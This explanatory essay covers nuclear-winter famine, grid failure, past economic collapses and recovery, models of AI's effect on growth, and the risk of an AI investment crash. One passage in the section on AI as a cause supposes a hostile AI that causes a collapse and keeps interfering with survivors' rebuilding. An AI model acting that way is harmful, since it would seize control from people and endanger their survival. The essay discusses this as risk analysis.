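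Critics have mostly disputed the soot estimates. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the fire from a nuclear bomb dropped on a suburb of Atlanta. They found that most of the smoke stayed too low to last, and that a war with 100 such bombs would barely change the climate. Supporters of the nuclear winter theory replied that an American suburb has much less to burn than a dense South Asian city, and that the simulation was too short for a firestorm to develop.

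Smoke from the large forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 rose into the stratosphere and stayed there for months, which gives Xia's team confidence. The fires are good evidence that sunlight lifts smoke, but they do not show how much soot a burning city would produce. Their smoke also contained at most 0.02 million tonnes of soot, 250 times less than in the mildest war.

The famine estimates also leave out changes that could raise or lower the toll. Farmers might switch to hardier crops, but they would also have less fuel and fertiliser. Soot damages the ozone layer and lets in more ultraviolet light. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that this would cause 5,300 to 9,800 extra deaths from skin cancer within 10 to 15 years of the mildest war, and up to 75,000 over the following century, far fewer than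 the 255 million people without food. The effect of the extra ultraviolet light on crops could matter much more, but nobody has yet worked it out.

### Losing the grid

A famine could also begin with a worldwide failure of electricity. Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023) estimated how this would affect harvests in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*. Several of them work with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a non-profit that studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe. A high-altitude nuclear explosion could cause such a failure, because its electromagnetic pulse can burn out electronics across a continent. So could a severe solar storm, coordinated cyberattacks, or a pandemic so deadly that power workers stayed at home. Manufacturers currently take 12 to 24 months to make a large transformer, and they need electricity to do it.

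The researchers divided the world's farmland into small squares and gathered data on the climate, fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation and machinery in each. They fitted a statistical model of how these factors affect yields of maize, rice, soya and wheat, which supply 57 per cent of the calories people eat, and used it to estimate yields without industrial inputs. Depending on the crop, yields would fall by 15 to 37 per cent in the first year, if farmers rationed their stocks, and by 35 to 48 per cent once the stocks were gone. Some regions in Europe, the Americas and Asia could lose as much as 75 per cent, while most African countries would lose less because their farmers already use fewer inputs.

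The real losses could well be worse. Moersdorf and colleagues expect their figures to be too low because they had no usable data on modern seed varieties. The model also estimates what an Iowa farm would produce without tractors from the yields of farms that already manage without them. Those farms have oxen, hand tools and people who know how to use them, and Iowa has very few of any of these. Yield figures also don't account for the difficulty of getting the grain to Chicago without lorries.

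*No Place to Hide?*, a review of which regions could best withstand a global catastrophe, concludes that places using little fertiliser or pesticide should keep producing about as much as they do now. It suggests that organic farms in richer countries would share some of this advantage. An interviewee in Advanced Science News' *Just how secure is the global food supply?* did not think organic farming was the solution, and preferred economic conditions in which farmers could develop methods suited to their own land.

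*Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) considers a sudden loss of all crops and finds that the United States could probably still feed itself with edible bacteria grown on natural gas in factories. Companies already make protein this way, mostly for animal feed. Even with no warning and with food stocks at their lowest point of the year, the country probably has enough construction capacity to build the factories before the food runs out.

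That depends on working steel mills, gas pipelines and building firms. Blouin, Jehn and Denkenberger warn in *Global Industrial Disruption Following Nuclear War* (2024) that a war between major powers could bring down industry around the world by breaking its supply chains. A nuclear war could therefore block sunlight and also shut down the factories meant to produce food without it.

### How deep past disasters went

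Economic records give a better idea of what countries have lived through. In *Macroeconomic Crises since 1870*, Barro and Ursúa (2008) collected GDP figures for 36 countries and consumer spending figures for 24. They counted every peak-to-trough fall of at least 10 per cent in GDP or consumption per person, however many years it took, and found 152 for GDP and 95 for consumption. A country had about a 3.5 per cent chance of entering such a crisis in any given year. The average fall was 21 to 22 per cent and lasted three and a half years.

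If the risk were the same every year, a country would have about an even chance of at least one crisis in 20 years. But the crises clustered, especially around the two world wars and the Great Depression. A country could go generations without one and then suffer at the same time as most of its trading partners.

*Macroeconomic Crises Since 1870* (2008), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of this research, reports that American GDP per person fell by 29 per cent between 1929 and 1933, and French GDP per person by 41 per cent during the Second World War. The Depression shows that a peacetime slump can be terrible, but most of the largest declines in Barro and Ursúa's data happened during wartime crises.

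The record probably understates how bad things can get. A country whose government has collapsed often stops collecting statistics, so its worst years may be missing. The record also includes no event since 1870 that comes close to a 90 per cent fall in harvests.

Disasters also leave lasting losses. In *Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters*, Nakamura, Steinsson and colleagues estimated that consumption falls by about 30 per cent over six years in a typical disaster, and that the country later recovers about half of the decline. If consumption starts at 100, it drops to 70 and then climbs back to about 85, which leaves it permanently about 15 per cent below the path it would have followed.

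Civil wars do similar damage. Paul Collier estimated that they reduce output per head by about 2.2 per cent for every year of fighting, so a seven-year war leaves a country some 14 per cent poorer than it would otherwise have been. Bombing can have little long-run effect. Edward Miguel and Gérard Roland found that the parts of Vietnam that the United States bombed most heavily were no poorer by 2002 than comparable districts. A likely explanation is that a functioning state can rebuild bridges and factories after bombing, but a civil war damages the state itself.

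### Why some countries bounce back

A little arithmetic shows why this matters. A common version of the relation between output, labour and capital is

$$Y = TFP \cdot K^{0.35} L^{0.65}$$

If bombs destroy half of a country's capital but spare its workers and its total factor productivity (TFP), output falls by about 22 per cent. Because capital is now scarce, each remaining unit produces 57 per cent more than before. Investment therefore earns unusually high returns, and the country grows quickly until it has replaced what it lost. If instead the capital survives but TFP halves because courts, trade and technical knowledge have broken down, output falls by half, and there is no shortage of capital to raise returns and speed the recovery.

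Germany and Japan were mostly in the first position after 1945. Output per head had fallen by half or more, yet both countries regained their pre-war level by the mid-1950s. In Hiroshima, where about 140,000 people died, a bank reopened and some trains were running within days, and the city regained its old population in little more than a decade. Both countries still had engineers, civil servants and skilled workers. They also had an occupying power that sent food and money, and a world economy to trade with. Even so, West German shops stayed half empty until the currency reform of June 1948 gave people money they trusted.

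Rome is the standard example of a recovery that took far longer. The city shrank from about a million people to 30,000 and did not pass its old peak until the 1930s. In *Goliath's Curse*, Kemp (2025) imagines a woman born in Roman Britain in 360, in a prosperous market town with coins and bathhouses. By sixty, she would have been living in a country without large towns or currency. But an aristocrat in southern France might have noticed little change except in who collected taxes, and the eastern half of the empire lasted another thousand years.

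Luke Kemp, who studies existential risk at Cambridge, also questions whether collapse left ordinary people worse off. Most ancient states relied on taxing, conscripting and enslaving their subjects. Kemp says people ate better and grew taller after the western Roman Empire fell (The Tyee, 2025). His modern example is Somalia, which lost its central government in 1991. Ten years later, deaths in childbirth had fallen by 30 per cent and infant deaths by 24 per cent, and Somalia had gained ground on Kenya and Ethiopia on most measures.

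Both examples describe the survivors. Fewer people on the same land can each eat more, and we can't learn from their skeletons how the others died. Somalia's figures compare life under the dictatorship with life a decade later, after the famine of 1991 and 1992 had killed at least 200,000 people. Kemp argues persuasively that the fall of a predatory state can be a relief for its subjects, but the relief may come after a great many of them have died.

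*The People's History of Collapse*, a largely sympathetic essay on the book, points out that Rome's fall was bad for many people who depended on its markets. Whole regions had specialised in a few goods and traded for everything else, and they had to reorganise when the trade stopped. Nearly everyone alive today depends on trade in the same way.

### Whether a global collapse would be permanent

Kemp expects the next collapse to be far worse than earlier ones. His publisher, Penguin (2025), says it would probably be "global, swift and irreversible". The International Environment Forum explains in its review that earlier collapses were regional, and that most people knew how to farm and could go back to feeding themselves. Kemp adds that the world now has around 10,000 nuclear warheads, and that collapse has usually hit cities hardest. He told the Guardian's Damian Carrington, in *‘Self-termination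 is most likely’*, that he is pessimistic about the future but optimistic about people.

The philosopher Will MacAskill is more hopeful in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He considers a disaster that kills 99 per cent of humanity. The 80 million or so survivors would be roughly as many people as were alive in 2500 BC, but they would have libraries, tools and machines they could take apart and copy. Some would be farmers, chemists or engineers. MacAskill thinks they would probably rebuild an industrial society, though it could take centuries. At 1 per cent growth a year, the population would take about 460 years to return to eight billion.

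History offers some evidence that societies can recover from catastrophe. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of all Europeans in the fourteenth century, and Europe's population recovered in about two hundred years without losing its technology. But the plague killed only about a tenth of the world's people, and no recorded disaster has killed more than a fifth. Jehn (2024) looked at much older downturns and guessed that a complex society might need 500 to 2,000 years to recover, but stressed that the data are thin.

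Even on the hopeful view, survivors could run into physical limits. The first industrial societies burned easily mined coal, and people have been using up what is left. Luisa Rodriguez, who researched recovery with the scientist Lewis Dartnell, considers extreme climate change the biggest danger. If the planet became much hotter, farming could be harder than it was for the first farmers and might stay that way for hundreds of thousands of years.

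Much writing on existential risk nevertheless assumes that humanity would recover from a collapse. *Irrecoverable collapse* traces this assumption to the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that the gap between losing 99 per cent of humanity and losing everyone is far greater than that between peace and losing 99 per cent. Much of the first gap disappears if the survivors never rebuild. Haydn Belfield, in a chapter of *How Worlds Collapse* (2023), considers both extinction after a collapse and a collapse without recovery unlikely, but does not rule out either.

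MacAskill's case seems somewhat better supported than Kemp's claim that collapse would be irreversible. Kemp shows convincingly that modern people would suffer more than Roman peasants did, because they depend on so many systems that could break. But their descendants would have thousands of years to try to rebuild and a written record of how it was done, so greater suffering does not imply that they could never succeed. No industrial civilisation has ever collapsed worldwide, however, so neither MacAskill nor Kemp has a real precedent to cite.

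### When AI is the cause

The famine estimates apply fairly easily to a war started by AI, because soot blocks sunlight however the war began. Estimates of frequency are harder to apply, because Barro and Ursúa's 3.5 per cent describes a world without advanced AI, and their data do not show whether AI would raise or lower it.

Dependence on AI might also make a famine worse once the power failed. *No Place to Hide?* warns that societies become more vulnerable to digital disruption as they build more digital technology into their infrastructure. A country that had relied on AI to run its farms, freight and payments could be left with few people who remembered how to do the work. But survivors who had an AI model stored on a laptop, and a solar panel to power it, might have a better technical library than the survivors of any earlier collapse.

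The arguments for recovery rely more on historical precedent than the famine estimates do. Germany and Japan recovered after the fighting had stopped, with help from a rich country that was still intact. A collapse caused by AI might leave no such country. If a hostile AI caused the collapse, it might also still be there to interfere, whereas MacAskill describes survivors who are free to rebuild as they like.

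Belfield thinks the more important question is which political and ethical systems would dominate a recovered world. A dictatorship that used AI to police its people might restore power stations and harvests within a few decades, but it could still be an existential catastrophe if nobody could ever remove it.

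## How AI could leave growth slow

Economists who expect AI to leave growth slow mostly accept that the technology works. They think it will speed up part of the economy while the rest limits output. US income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1870, and Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) points out that electrification, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics and the computer did not change that average. The economy may have needed all of them just to keep growing at that rate. AI could likewise transform many jobs without raising growth.

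### Acemoglu's estimate

In 2024 the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, who won a Nobel Prize that autumn, published the best-known pessimistic estimate. He calculated how much AI would raise total factor productivity (TFP) over ten years:

$$\Delta TFP = \text{share of GDP from affected tasks} \times \text{average cost saving}$$

According to the critical essay *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, Acemoglu derived the share from two other studies. One classed about 20 per cent of tasks as exposed to AI, and the other implied that automation would be worth its cost in 23 per cent of those, which leaves 4.6 per cent of the economy. Early experiments with AI tools for writing and customer service had cut labour costs by about 27 per cent. Because labour made up only a little over half of total costs, he put the overall saving at 14.4 per cent.

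$$0.20 \times 0.23 \times 0.144 \approx 0.0066$$

Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by 0.66 per cent over a decade, adding less than 0.07 percentage points a year to growth. (An earlier draft gave 0.71 per cent, which AI Frontiers quotes.) He thought even this might be too high, because the experiments had tested AI on easy tasks. It is easy to check a tax return, but much harder to tell whether a doctor has diagnosed a cough correctly or a teacher has handled a class well, and he expected AI to do no better than imitate the average person at such work.

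Some of Acemoglu's inputs have held up better than others. The 23 per cent was always the weakest, because it came from a study of computer vision rather than language models. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, use much the same multiplication with newer measurements. They estimate that by mid-2026 people were making significant use of AI in tasks that account for 14 per cent of all pay, three times the share that Acemoglu expected to be worth automating within ten years. But people used it for only about a tenth of the work within those tasks, so AI was involved in some 1.4 per cent of all work, which is still below his ten-year figure. His 27 per cent saving is at the low end of the roughly 26 to 36 per cent that trials and leading firms now report.

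Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used different inputs in the same kind of calculation and got about 0.7 percentage points a year, ten times Acemoglu's result. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) also updates both inputs. It counts a job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities, which can give a very different exposed share from counting individual tasks.

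*Contra Acemoglu on AI* mainly objects that the estimate is presented as covering AI's whole effect on the economy but excludes the most important channels from the start. The criticism is fair, because the formula counts gains from making existing tasks cheaper but not gains from AI that discovers new materials or designs better AI. People who expect explosive growth think most of the gain will come from these omitted sources.

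### Weak links

Suppose a firm takes six months to design a block of flats and the council then takes six months to approve it, so the firm completes one project a year. If AI cuts the design time to nothing, the firm completes two a year. Further improvements in AI won't raise that number, because approval still takes six months.

Economists call tasks like these complements, because more of one does little good without more of the other. For two equally important tasks, output is

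$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2} Y_1^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \tfrac{1}{2} Y_2^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

where $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ are the amounts of each task that people or machines perform. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily one task can make up for a shortage of the other. Below 1, the tasks are complements. Take $\sigma = 0.5$ and start with both tasks at 100, so that output is also 100. Doubling the first task raises output to 133, and multiplying it by ten raises output to 182. Even an infinite amount gets output only to 200, the same doubling as with the flats. If $\sigma$ were 2, multiplying the first task by ten would raise output to 433, and there would be no ceiling.

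Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply this idea to the whole economy. If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that now make up a share $s$ of GDP, and nothing else changed, output would rise by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

Software is about 2 per cent of US GDP, so with $\sigma = 0.5$, unlimited free software would make the country about 2 per cent richer. If all cognitive work, assumed to be a third of GDP, became unlimited and free, the gain would be 19 per cent with $\sigma = 0.3$, 50 per cent with 0.5 and 238 per cent with 0.75. Jones and Tonetti prefer 0.3. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5 and note that published estimates range from below 1 to above 1. The uncertainty about $\sigma$ is large enough to account for most of the disagreement between pessimists and optimists.

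The formula also holds the output of all other tasks fixed. In practice, some of the displaced programmers and analysts would move into work machines could not do, which would ease the bottleneck and increase the gain.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate what happens as automation spreads. If machines keep improving at the rate they have across American business since 1950, growth rises so slowly that incomes in 2060 are only 13 per cent higher than they would be at a constant growth rate. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. Infinite income is a sign that the equations no longer describe a real economy, but the result shows how much growth depends on whether the last few tasks can be automated.

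In a third possibility, the closest to stagnation, people must always do 5 per cent of tasks, such as caring for a confused dementia patient overnight. With $\sigma = 0.3$, unlimited automation of everything else would make the economy about 3.6 times as large. Growth would then fall below today's rate, to the rate at which people get better at the remaining work, which Jones and Tonetti assume to be 0.5 per cent a year.

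Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the wider disagreement largely to weak links, which economists treat as serious constraints and many AI researchers do not. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects automation sooner than Jones does, and so predicts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in the fastest scenario it attributes to Jones.

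Much of the optimists' case depends on AI doing research. If AI can do science, it can work on the bottlenecks, for example by designing robots that can rewire a house. The number of researchers would then depend on the supply of computing power instead of the number of people. Ben Jones, whose work Agrawal and colleagues summarise, replies that research has weak links of its own, because somebody still has to run the physical experiments, get approval for the results and persuade people to use them. He concludes that an AI able to do many kinds of task would help more than one with superhuman ability at a few.

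### Slow adoption and the productivity J-curve

Firms may take years to adopt AI even where it could do the work. According to US Census Bureau surveys cited by Korinek and colleagues, 18 per cent of American firms used AI in late 2025. These were mostly larger firms, and they had about 32 per cent of all employees. According to AI Frontiers, electrification took 40 years and computerisation took 20.

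Adopting AI can also make productivity look worse before it looks better. Suppose a firm has 100 employees who produce 100 units a year. It takes ten of them off their normal work for a year to reorganise the business around AI, and output drops to 90. Statisticians record a 10 per cent fall in productivity because they do not count the reorganisation as output. The next year the ten return to their normal work, and the firm produces 120 units. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called this pattern the productivity J-curve, after its shape on a graph.

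Computers seem to have followed the J-curve. US labour productivity grew by about 1.5 per cent a year from the early 1970s to the mid-1990s, while offices adopted computers, and then by nearly 3 per cent a year for about a decade. After that it slowed again. The J-curve therefore gives some reason to expect faster growth after today's disappointing figures, but that growth may be temporary.

It also makes pessimism hard to test, because a technology that will eventually raise growth can produce the same weak statistics for years as one that never will. A better test would be whether firms that reorganised early start to outperform similar firms that did not.

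People who expect explosive growth think AI will spread faster than electricity did because it can do some of the reorganising that adoption requires, such as rewriting old software, training staff and filling in compliance forms. Goldman Sachs, in a forecast cited by AI Frontiers, expects AI to add 1.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth, reasoning that investors will pay to remove obstacles once they can see the returns. The OECD, which gives more weight to institutional obstacles, expects about half a point.

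### Energy and regulation

AI needs electricity, but power stations and grid connections take longer to build than data centres. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres would use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, more than double their 2024 consumption but just under 3 per cent of the world's electricity. The world can probably generate that much, but getting it to particular places on time is harder. According to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a typical American power project that opened in 2023 had applied to join the grid nearly five years earlier.

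Power shortages limit how much AI a country can run, but better chips and more efficient models keep increasing the amount of work AI can do with each unit of electricity. Shortages therefore seem more likely to delay growth than to prevent it.

Regulation could delay AI adoption for longer, because some of the largest sectors of the economy are also the most heavily regulated. AI Frontiers gives the example of software that reads medical scans more accurately than most radiologists. Before a hospital can rely on it, regulators have to approve it as a medical device, insurers have to decide how to pay for it, and someone has to settle who is liable for a missed tumour.

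If AI speeds up other industries while health care and education stay as they are, the slow sectors will take up a growing share of spending. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s. If productivity grows by 3 per cent a year in sectors that make up 60 per cent of the economy and by 0.5 per cent in the rest, overall growth is 2 per cent. If the fast sectors then become so cheap that their share of spending falls to 40 per cent, overall growth drops to 1.5 per cent, although no sector has slowed down.

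Governments can change the rules when delay does enough harm. Regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines less than a year after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, although earlier vaccines had usually taken many years. But the trials still took months, because researchers had to wait for enough volunteers to catch the disease. Faster regulators and more capable AI could not have removed that wait entirely.

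### Lower wages and weak demand

Workers are also customers. If AI takes their income, firms may have trouble selling what the machines produce.

In the most extreme of Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, US output in 2030 is 32 per cent higher than it would be without AI, but total labour income is almost unchanged. Nearly all the gain goes to the owners of capital. If output without AI is 100, with 60 going to workers and 40 to owners, then with AI workers still get about 60 and owners get 72. If, for illustration, workers spend 90 per cent of their income on consumption and owners spend 50 per cent, consumption rises from 74 to 90 while output rises from 100 to 132. The amount left for others to buy therefore grows from 26 to 42.

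Investment can fill the gap in spending while firms are building data centres. If construction stops, sales fall short and firms lay off workers, who then spend less too. Korinek and colleagues leave this feedback out of their model, so their figures can't be used to estimate how bad the downturn could get.

However, central banks can counter weak demand by cutting interest rates, and governments can do so by taxing the gains from AI and redistributing some of them. In the extreme scenario, a transfer of about 9 per cent of GDP would restore the income of workers in cognitive occupations, and everyone else would still be more than 20 per cent better off. Optimists can add that owners' savings pay for more machines, which make other workers more productive. When Korinek and colleagues assume that investors supply as much capital as firms want at the usual return, the average wage in the extreme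 scenario is 30 per cent higher than it would be without AI.

Mediocre AI could be worse for workers than highly capable AI. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo use the term "so-so technologies" for machines that replace people without saving much money. In a variant of the model where AI is only moderately productive, creates no new tasks for people and runs into a shortage of capital, GDP is 7.2 per cent higher in 2030, but workers lose income equal to 4.3 per cent of what GDP would have been. Compensating cognitive workers would take 84 per cent of the gain. A government that found it politically hard to redistribute a small part of a huge windfall would probably find this harder.

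### Knowledge collapse

AI could also slow growth by weakening the human learning it draws on. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models a society in which good decisions need both shared general knowledge and knowledge of one's own situation.

Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), a summary for general readers, uses the example of someone investing their savings. They need general knowledge, such as how shares differ from government bonds and how the economy is doing, and personal knowledge, such as how much risk they can bear and when they will want the money. People who work this out for themselves learn both at once, and a little of what they learn reaches other people. An AI adviser that gives good personal recommendations removes much of the reason to make the effort. Each person may be better off taking the advice, but shared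 knowledge stops growing.

The two kinds of knowledge are complements, so people gain less from studying their own situation when general knowledge is poor. This can turn a decline in general knowledge into a collapse. In a simplified example, a tenth of general knowledge goes out of date every year, and people's learning adds new knowledge equal to a tenth of the existing stock, so the stock stays constant. If AI halves the amount people learn, the stock shrinks by 5 per cent a year and halves in under 14 years. It keeps shrinking after that, because a smaller stock leads to less learning each year.

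In the full model, this happens only if AI is accurate enough and people readily cut back their effort. Welfare therefore rises with AI's accuracy up to a point and then falls. Stone Center concludes that societies already past the tipping point should pause the use of AI agents to rebuild public knowledge, then permanently cap the agents' accuracy. Better ways of pooling what people know would make a collapse less likely without making AI less accurate.

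Joseph Stiglitz and Màxim Ventura-Bolet raise a similar worry about the supply of information. As Agrawal and colleagues summarise their argument, if AI passes on information perfectly, whoever gathered it earns less from it and has less reason to gather more. A newspaper that pays for an investigation earns little from it if readers can learn the findings from a chatbot.

Some evidence supports the early steps. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, fell by about a quarter within six months of ChatGPT's release. This shows people sharing less on one public site, which is much narrower than general knowledge disappearing. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model's generations are identical and never overlap. In real societies, older people pass on what they know, and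 Robbins argues that including them would change the model's main results about stability.

People who expect explosive growth would question whether general knowledge has to keep coming from human learning. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, reduced problems that had taken months to a few hours, so AI can add to general knowledge as well as draw on it. But AlphaFold learned from protein structures that scientists had spent decades working out in laboratories. Knowledge collapse seems most plausible in fields where AI cannot easily check its own answers and still depends on people to report what happened. It is also among the slower routes to stagnation, because people's existing knowledge would take years to fade.

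### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues put several of these disagreements into one model of the US economy. In the model, the economy grows 2 per cent a year without AI, and AI affects only cognitive jobs. Its three scenarios all begin with the same measurements from mid-2026.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks within AI's reach | 20% | 30% | 50% |
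| Share of the work in those tasks done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost saving on work done with AI | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Annual TFP growth | 1.2% | 2.3% | 7.3% |
| Labour's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the modest scenario, TFP is 0.7 per cent higher by 2030 than it would be without AI, which is close to Acemoglu's forecast but sooner. Growth is 2.4 per cent, compared with the 2 per cent that the model assumes without AI, so this scenario would be hard to tell apart from stagnation. Growth in the substantial scenario would beat the fastest year of the 1990s technology boom, but only the extreme scenario reaches the three-to-five-fold increase in TFP growth that some economists require before they call AI transformative.

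AI-driven research adds little to growth in any of the scenarios. In the extreme scenario, AI raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 per cent by 2030, because discoveries take time to accumulate and laboratory research still requires physical work. Korinek and colleagues say this figure is probably too low, since their model leaves out some of the ways research and automation could speed each other up. The model also leaves out rapid progress in robotics.

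Other omissions make the results too optimistic. The model leaves out financial crises, political upheaval and catastrophes, and AI doesn't reduce growth in any of the three scenarios. Korinek and colleagues also don't assign probabilities to the scenarios, so the modest scenario's place in the first column doesn't indicate how likely it is.

Almost all the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027. Ordinary growth in 2026 is therefore compatible with all of them.

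### Rapid progress in AI, slow growth in GDP

AI's abilities have improved much faster than the pessimistic case would suggest. The Remote Labor Index, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents do at least as well as professionals on freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. The best agent initially scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 per cent, about twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

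A hypothetical example shows how such a rise affects costs. Suppose a freelancer charges $600 for a project, an AI attempt costs $20, and checking it costs $100. If the attempt fails, the client still has to pay the freelancer. At a 2.5 per cent success rate, trying AI first costs $705 on average, which is more than hiring the freelancer directly. At 41.3 per cent it costs about $472, a saving of 21 per cent, and at 90 per cent it costs $180, a saving of 70 per cent. A long period in which better AI made no economic difference could therefore end quite suddenly.

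The same month, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, published an assessment of progress at Anthropic. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic withheld from the published version most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate is early support for the idea that AI can speed up innovation, at least in AI research, where software can run many of the experiments and score the results.

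Given both findings, Acemoglu's 2024 estimate for 2034 now looks too low, because it assumes AI will stay limited to a small set of easy tasks. Freelance projects include some of what he called hard tasks, since clients have particular tastes and there is no simple formula for success.

But neither finding shows how much AI the economy will use. In Korinek and colleagues' framework, the gain in TFP is approximately

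$$\Delta TFP \approx 0.6 \times m \times d \times a$$

where 0.6 is labour's share of income, $m$ the share of tasks within AI's reach, $d$ the share of that work done with AI, and $a$ the saving on each piece of work, measured as a logarithm. Suppose AI could do every cognitive task, which would make $m$ 0.62, and saved as much on each as in the extreme scenario, where $a$ is 0.8. If firms still used it for only a tenth of that work, as they did in mid-2026, TFP would rise by about 3 per cent in total. With $d$ at 0.6, the gain would be roughly 18 per cent.

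The Remote Labor Index and METR's assessment are mainly evidence about $m$ and $a$. They bear on $d$ indirectly, because people use AI more when it fails less. Use therefore seems unlikely to stay near a tenth for long, but neither shows whether hospitals, schools and building firms will take three years or thirty to adopt AI. AI Frontiers suggests watching whether adoption is spreading into heavily regulated work such as health care. By that measure, the evidence still favoured the sceptics in May 2026.

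The history of computers suggests that AI could become much more capable without speeding up economic growth. Conversable Economist reports that an ordinary desktop computer is about 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, yet US growth over the same period stayed near 2 per cent a year. AI may have a larger effect because it can take over whole jobs, including the work of improving AI. Still, several more years of ordinary growth are quite possible, even if the models keep improving at their present speed.

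AI could be dangerous even if growth stayed slow. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links may delay the benefits of AI while bringing some of its dangers forward. Faster growth requires machines to take over nearly all the links in the chain, but an attacker has to break only one. An AI that is superhuman at programming but ordinary at everything else might add very little to GDP and still help someone hack the financial system.

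## How an AI boom could end in a market crash

Share prices can collapse even if AI is as useful as its makers promise. A share is a claim on a company's future profits, so its price falls when investors expect smaller profits or want a higher return for the risk of holding it. A crash could come if AI disappoints, if it is good enough to ruin existing businesses, or if investors have paid or borrowed too much for a technology that works.

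In the Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026), the economics writer Duncan Weldon describes how investors moved from one of these fears to another within about two years. For a long time, pessimists thought that the technology would not work as well as hoped and that the money spent on it would be wasted. Early in 2026 they feared that it worked too well, and the shares of software companies fell sharply. By September they had returned to older worries about inflated prices, too much money in too few companies, and companies that finance their own customers.

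### What would make prices fall

A simple formula for the price of a share is

$$P = \frac{D}{r - g}$$

where $D$ is the cash the share will pay its owner next year, $r$ the yearly return that investors require, and $g$ the rate at which they expect the payments to grow. If a share will pay $5, investors require 8 per cent and they expect growth of 5 per cent, it is worth about $167. If they lower their growth forecast to 4 per cent, the price drops to $125. That is a fall of a quarter, in a company that is still growing. If they keep the forecast and require a return of 9 per cent, perhaps because interest rates have gone up, the price also drops to $125, without any news about AI.

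A slow-growing company is much less exposed. With expected growth of 1 per cent, the same share would be worth about $71, and if expected growth fell to zero, the price would drop by only an eighth.

AI companies must earn a great deal for their investments to pay off. Weldon expects the "hyperscalers", the companies that run the largest data centres, to invest around $800 billion in 2026. If that equipment lasts five years and investors want a 10 per cent return, the companies need to earn about $211 billion a year from it after paying for electricity and staff. If they spent the same amount every year, they would soon need more than $1 trillion a year. The actual requirement is somewhat lower because buildings outlast chips and some of the equipment serves older businesses such as online advertising.

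AI could eventually repay the investment in it, but too slowly for people who expected the money by 2028. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimated in December 2026 that AI could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points to yearly productivity growth if people used it more widely and intensively. According to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026), the OECD also found that fewer than 10 per cent of people use AI every day, and that most firms with AI have not yet reorganised their work around it.

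If AI works very well, the losers may be companies that don't build data centres. *Divergent*, by the asset manager Robeco, reports that shares in financial firms, commercial property brokers, freight companies and data providers fell sharply in early 2026. Investors feared that AI would replace what these companies sell.

Shareholders in AI companies could also lose money even if the technology succeeds. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) warned in its April 2026 *World Economic Outlook* that stronger competition could reduce the profit margins investors expect and set off an abrupt correction, even if AI made the economy more productive. For example, an AI company might charge $10 for a task that costs it $4. If rivals force the price down to $5, customers pay half as much and the company's profit falls from $6 to $1.

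Economists seemed calmer than investors during the early-2026 sell-off. Robeco cites a February poll by the University of Chicago's Clark Center in which nearly 60 per cent of economists expected AI to have a negligible effect on the neutral real interest rate, which is the rate, after inflation, that neither speeds up the economy nor slows it down. A large surge in growth would normally raise this rate because firms would want to borrow more. But these economists may still have expected AI to have large effects, since it could also shift income to rich people, who save more of it, and that would push the rate back down.

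### How large the boom is

Weldon quotes forecasts from the bank Goldman Sachs, which thinks even $800 billion is an underestimate of the investment under way.

| AI investment as a share of GDP | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.8% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| World | 0.9% | 1.3% | 1.4% |

Goldman notes that investment in earlier general-purpose technologies peaked at 2 to 5 per cent of GDP, so the AI boom is not unusually large. The comparison is only mildly reassuring, because some of those booms ended in crashes.

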